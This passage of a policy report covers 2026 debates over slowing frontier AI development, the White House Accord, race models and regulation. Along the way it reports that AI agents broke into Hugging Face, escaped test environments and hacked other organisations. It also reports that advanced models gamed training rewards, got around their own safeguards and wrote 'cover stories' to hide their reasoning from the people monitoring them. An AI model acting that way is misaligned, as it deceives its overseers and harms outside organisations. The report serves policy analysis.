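The change doesn't seem to have hurt the model's general standing. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. A month later, the model led all those with public weights on the Progress Index, a ranking by the independent tester Artificial Analysis, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). The fact that anyone can download such a strong model also lends some support to Mo's objection.

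### Why an unreleased model can still do harm

Two kinds of model broke into Hugging Face. The more capable one was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so no decision about a launch could have prevented the attack. In a post quoted by Axios, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research wrote that a "smart misaligned model will cause harm during training or internal evals already."

Developers have good reasons to use their best models before releasing them, because the models can write code, run experiments and help train their successors. Inside the company, the models may also have access to computing clusters and valuable data that no customer's agent could reach, and testers sometimes switch off the models' safeguards. A company that delays a launch but keeps using the model protects the public from misuse by customers, but offers much less protection against a model that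 acts on its own.

OpenAI's August measures dealt with some of this. The company now requires a model like Astra to pass tests of its behaviour before staff can use it. Its monitoring system is supposed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something suspicious. If the alert is serious, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm before they must pause the work. An agent that takes a step every ten seconds could take 360 steps in that hour. OpenAI has since described automatic systems that can stop an agent sooner.

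By November, some staff doubted that such measures were enough. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' most capable internal models could be released safely. Some wanted to keep future models for internal use only, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

The sources said that more capable models are better at finding ways to earn rewards in training without doing the task properly, sometimes by getting around their own safeguards. They said the most advanced models also hide their reasoning or write a harmless-looking "cover story" for the people checking it. OpenAI had already publicly reported milder signs of this concealment in Astra.

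Some employees also feared that executives would put profit before safety. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal doesn't by itself make it safe, and that the company might slow down even if doing so hurt the company. The spokesperson cited a recent model whose early training Anthropic had delayed to improve security.

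The sources were anonymous, and "many employees" could mean a small minority at companies with thousands of staff. But employees see things that customers can't. Parekh describes one research run at Anthropic in which an unreleased model produced 31 million tokens in about 36 hours, roughly ten times what the most generous $200-a-month subscription would allow in that time. If some faults appear only after very long runs, the developer's staff will usually see them first.

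Keeping an AI model internal also hides it from competitors, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model this kind of secrecy makes restraint harder. A developer that delays a launch but keeps using the AI model for research may appear to have slowed down while it is pulling ahead.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a section on how the company used the model internally before release. This gives outsiders some information about internal use, but developers usually publish a system card at launch, so a model that stays inside the company may never have one.

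## Attempts to slow down together in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each held back models in 2026, but only for weeks at a time. From July, employees and then chief executives of the leading developers asked for slower AI development across all their companies. By the end of September they had the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety checks that doesn't limit how fast they develop AI.

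### Why a company asks for a rule that binds everyone

A company that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals, while everyone shares the benefit of the extra safety. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) called this problem a prisoner's dilemma, a term from game theory that also describes the earlier example of two firms choosing a launch date.

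Gan's model gives an idea of what a company would lose by slowing down alone. In it, three equally advanced labs each have a one-in-three chance of winning the main commercial prize. The model implies that a lab's chance falls to about 29% if it takes three months longer than its rivals, and to 17% if it takes a year longer. If all three take the same extra time, their chances don't change. A chief executive who wants more time for testing therefore has a selfish reason to want rivals to delay by the same amount.

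Delaying also reduces the risk more when all the labs do it. If one of the three racing labs in the model cuts capability research from 50% to 10% of its computing power, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 68%. If all three do, it falls to 52%. With a cut to 5%, the chance falls to 65% if one lab makes it and 40% if all three do.

In this model, a promise between the labs would not be enough, because once they had all slowed to the pace that is best for the group, each would gain by speeding up again. Someone would have to monitor the labs and punish cheating, which is a good reason for companies to take their request to governments.

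### From the July letter to the September calls

Staff at several developers spoke first, publishing an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives had signed. Willison (2026) later reported 1,324 signatures, including those of Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ilya Sutskever, who had left the company in 2024.

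The signatories wanted the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). They asked for the ability to slow down, but did not ask anyone to use it yet. Such a tool might let one country check how much computing power another is using to train models.

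The request was so limited that OpenAI could support it as a company. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes OpenAI's statement that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Sam Altman said on a podcast that developers might have to slow down to give society time to "harden" against new abilities.

The September statements were more urgent. On 6 September, three days after OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep growing at full speed for much longer. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced the same day that it had built an "automated research intern". Two days later it announced that an unreleased model more powerful than Astra had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

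Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, said on 8 September that he was leaving because he did not want to contribute to its race with OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and stayed, publicly supported him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10% and wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", though he thought Anthropic was trying its best. These statements are hard to explain as advertising, since Coxon gave up his job and Hubinger admitted that his own team had no solution.

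The chief executives followed within days. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face breach. He feared that within six to 12 months, a similar but more capable group of agents could take over computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

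Amodei also explained why he had not supported a pause in 2023. Models at the time were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, so researchers would have learned little about those dangers from the extra time. He compared studying the dangers then to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to study the models they already had.

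His plan had three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Altman also called for slower development, as NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reported on 12 September. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, backed Amodei's call, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026).

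### What the Accord requires

President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for all AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Sundar Pichai for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI, and Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia. Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese developers did not sign.

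The Accord describes four layers of checks for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, both in training and in use. The controls cover hacking, biological and chemical dangers, and should stop models from breaking into systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
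4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The last layer addresses the risk that executives will dismiss internal safety warnings. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had done this months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). An employee whose warning is dismissed might have more success with directors who don't run the business.

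But the Accord has no legal force and sets no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and left open whether the four layers should eventually become law. Amodei told reporters the Accord was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies had accepted responsibility because of the president's leadership.

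All six companies later agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026). Minimum standards for the internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work a month before they have a common standard to apply. The companies will also choose their own auditors, which could make an auditor reluctant to report bad news.

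The companies also don't have to publish what the auditors find. Without published results, customers and rivals can't tell a company that passed its audit easily from one that barely passed. The government had already set up a confidential process for reviewing frontier models, under a voluntary framework that supports an executive order of 2 June. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocates objected to this process, which gives the government priority access, and asked Trump to publish the framework.

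### Why better safety checks may not slow the race

The Accord doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI, how much computing power they use for research or when they launch a product. Gan concludes that the Accord will not slow the race, because hiring an auditor doesn't reduce what a lab gains from arriving early.

Better safety work can even encourage labs to go faster. In Gan's model, if the audits made safety research 25% more productive and the labs kept to their old speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But because speed is then less dangerous, each lab raises its research share from 50% to 61%, and the chance falls only to 66%. The extra speed cancels about a quarter of the improvement.

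The same thing happens if every lab must devote more of its computing power to safety. The risk still falls considerably, so in this model the Accord could do a lot of good without slowing anyone down. Passing the four layers into law would make them binding but still let each lab choose its speed.

Gan does not model the audits themselves, which could cause some delay. If an auditor finds that an agent ignores its instructions, the board committee is supposed to have the fault fixed, which takes time. OpenAI had dropped GPT-6.1 Astra for that kind of fault the day before the signing. How much the audits slow a company will depend on whether it launches while a serious finding is still open.

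Audits could also make a later agreement on speed easier. Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that firms can pace themselves only if they can see what their rivals are doing. An auditor inside a company could check its use of computing power as well as its safety controls, but this would help only if rivals or a regulator learned the results.

Gan finds one other arrangement, besides a common rule, that would slow the labs to the pace they would choose together. If every lab immediately published everything it learned about making models more capable, none could get ahead by hurrying. Real companies publish late and keep their best methods private. Full publication would also help anyone who wanted to misuse the methods, and it would help foreign rivals, an effect the model leaves out.

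### Amodei's November proposal

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, went beyond the Accord and outlined a law. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and audits, and evaluators who work inside the companies. It would also limit how fast AI could improve itself and let the government block risky training. Amodei suggested that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

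Suppose a developer takes 180 days to produce each much stronger model, and must then wait 90 days before starting work on the next. It would produce four new generations in three years instead of six. If AI shortened the cycle to 30 days, the same wait would make development four times slower. A fixed wait therefore has a much larger effect on explosive progress than on slow progress. The real delay would be shorter, because staff could keep working with the older model. Regulators would also have to decide what counts as "much stronger".

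Amodei still believes that one careful company can influence the others, an idea he calls a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is his own account, but the idea is plausible for practices that are easy to adopt, such as giving evaluators a desk and a login. Slowing down is much harder, and Amodei too wants a law for that.

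Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals had met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. In September, McDaniel (2026) found in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that lawmakers were more willing to regulate AI, but warned that the process might be slow.

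### "The Chinese won't pause"

On 8 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause "because the Chinese won't pause". He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead in AI. Amodei partly agrees. He opposes a general pause because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he wants the United States to keep its limits on chip exports.

Developers could also slow down without stopping. If American developers were nine months ahead of Chinese ones, they could spend six extra months on safety and still be ahead. But they could do this only once, and they would have to know the size of their lead. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. He therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible,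 partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, American developers would resume at the slowest pace that kept them from losing.

The philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum challenge the idea that racing serves a country's own interests. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025) they make three arguments:

- Racing is more dangerous than its supporters admit. It raises the risk of catastrophe, leaves safety research too little time to work, and could make nuclear war more likely. A country that expects its rival to gain permanent control has a reason to attack before that happens.
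- Winning may be worth less than supporters expect. The first country to build AGI might not be able to dominate the others completely, especially if they have nuclear weapons.
- Countries have alternatives. Cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence, could secure most of the benefits at a much lower risk.

Bessent's claim that nothing else would matter depends on the second point. A government might accept a large risk to come first if the winner gains total and permanent control, but the same risk makes little sense if the loser can catch up a year later or defend itself.

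The third argument is harder to settle, because no authority stands above the United States and China to enforce an agreement. The two countries would need a way to check each other's data centres, and either might cheat. They have at least started on something smaller, a hotline for reporting AI incidents, and Amodei welcomed the White House's steps to set it up. Bessent's argument also gives China a reason to race, since a Chinese official could say the same about the Americans.

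### Who would gain from the rules

Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg*. The term describes regulation that ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control. If the required assessments and audits cost $20 million a year, they would take about 0.04% of Anthropic's revenue, which was running at about $46 billion a year in mid-2026, but 20% of the revenue of a start-up making $100 million a year.

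Lawmakers can deal with much of this by applying the rules only to frontier developers, which already spend billions of dollars on computing power. A harder problem is that a common speed limit tends to keep the leader in the lead. Dave Karpf, who studies political communication, observed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down.

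Sacks and Karpf have similar suspicions but draw opposite conclusions. Sacks welcomed an accord under which the companies police themselves, while Karpf questions whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all. Karpf objects to Amodei setting the pace, which does not rule out a law that elected politicians write and an independent agency enforces.

Keeping competitors out could also reduce the danger. In Gan's model, two racing labs put 11% of their computing power into capability research and face a 53% chance of catastrophe, while four labs put in 95% and face an 81% chance. But customers would probably pay more for AI if only two companies sold it, and those companies would have great power. A rule that directly limits every lab's speed could reduce the risk without excluding newcomers.

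Whatever Amodei's motives, his proposal would also restrict Anthropic. The 60- to 90-day wait would apply to the company, which says AI already helps build its models. Exceptions in the final law that suit the companies that lobbied for it would be one sign of regulatory capture.

### Competition law

Competition law exists to stop rivals from agreeing to compete less. If OpenAI and Anthropic privately agreed to delay their next models by three months, each could keep selling its old models without worrying that the other would release a better one. Customers would have to wait, and a court might treat the deal like an agreement to restrict supply. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

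American law leaves room for cooperation. Gan cites Justice Department guidance that applies a "rule of reason" to qualifying joint ventures and work on technical standards. Under this rule, courts weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition instead of condemning it automatically. A shared test for dangerous hacking ability has a good chance of passing this review. Gan thinks the law can distinguish standards for safety and research speed from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim that an exemption would be harmless.

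Even the Accord may carry some legal risk. The law firm Crowell & Moring, which Gan cites, warned that the signatories' promise to meet regularly might raise competition concerns. The Accord's commitments cover safety controls, not speed, which makes a legal challenge less likely but also limits what the meetings can achieve.

This objection counts much more against private deals than against slowing down, because companies that obey a speed limit set by Congress have not conspired with one another. An executive who sincerely wants to slow down has both a legal and a commercial reason to ask for a law.

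### Asking in public and lobbying in private

Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, responded to the September statements by warning that technology companies have a long history of "messaging one thing and then paying their lobbyists" and trade associations to do the opposite. A company can benefit from both, because the public request makes it look responsible and the lobbying blocks what it requested.

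The charge is hard to check for any one company. American lobbying reports show how much a company spent and which bills its lobbyists discussed, but they don't have to show which side the lobbyists took. A trade association can also oppose a bill on behalf of members that never mention it in public.

A developer that sincerely wants regulation could easily answer Bores by publishing its position on every important AI bill, along with the changes its lobbyists asked for, and by leaving any trade association that campaigned against its stated view. Amodei's November outline makes it somewhat easier to hold Anthropic to its word, because reporters can compare five written principles with what the company's lobbyists tell Congress, while a general call to slow down gives them much less to compare.

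Bores's warning applies less well to people such as Coxon and Hubinger, who spoke for themselves and don't direct their employers' lobbying. A company may lobby against a slowdown even if its staff want one.

### What companies released after the calls

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic stopped launching products.

| Date in 2026 | Company and launch |
|---|---|
| 22 September | OpenAI: GPT-6 Sol and Luna |
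| 29 September | OpenAI: a range of agent products, including a personal assistant |
| 9 November | Anthropic: Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
| 17 November | OpenAI: GPT-6.2 Astra |

OpenAI presented its agent products on the day Brockman signed the Accord. Basu says they are designed to make AI more persistent and independent in everyday life. The company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

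Claude Fable 5.2 was a large improvement. On the Remote Labor Index, which gives agents real freelance projects, it matched or beat a human professional's work 41.3% of the time. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.2 came out 69 days after Fable 5.1, which came out 84 days after Fable 5. So Anthropic's gap between versions shortened after Amodei asked for a slower pace.

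He may have been sincere despite these launches. He had written that progress would "still seem fast", and Anthropic had probably done much of the work on Fable 5.2 before September. OpenAI also dropped one model and paused some training that month. But no developer published a target for its speed, so outsiders have nothing to measure these launches against. A company could state how long it will test each new generation, or what share of its computing power it will use for capability research, and report the figure every quarter.

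### What regulators can compel

The European Union has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). At Anthropic's mid-2026 pace, a 3% fine would be about $1.4 billion, or 11 days of revenue. A company that expected a long delay to cost more than that might risk the fine, but losing access to the European market would be much harder to accept.

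Reuters (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations. But some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers this kind of testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). If they are right, the Commission can control what companies sell in Europe but has much less power over the unreleased models that caused some of these incidents.

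In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has used its existing power over unfair and deceptive business practices. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency had ordered both companies to produce information. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later in October, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

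The FTC can't use this power to limit how fast the industry moves, but it can ask whether a company kept its promises to customers. This could give the Accord some legal force. If a company announces that an independent auditor has checked its controls and this is false, the FTC could treat the announcement as deceptive. This risk also gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague.
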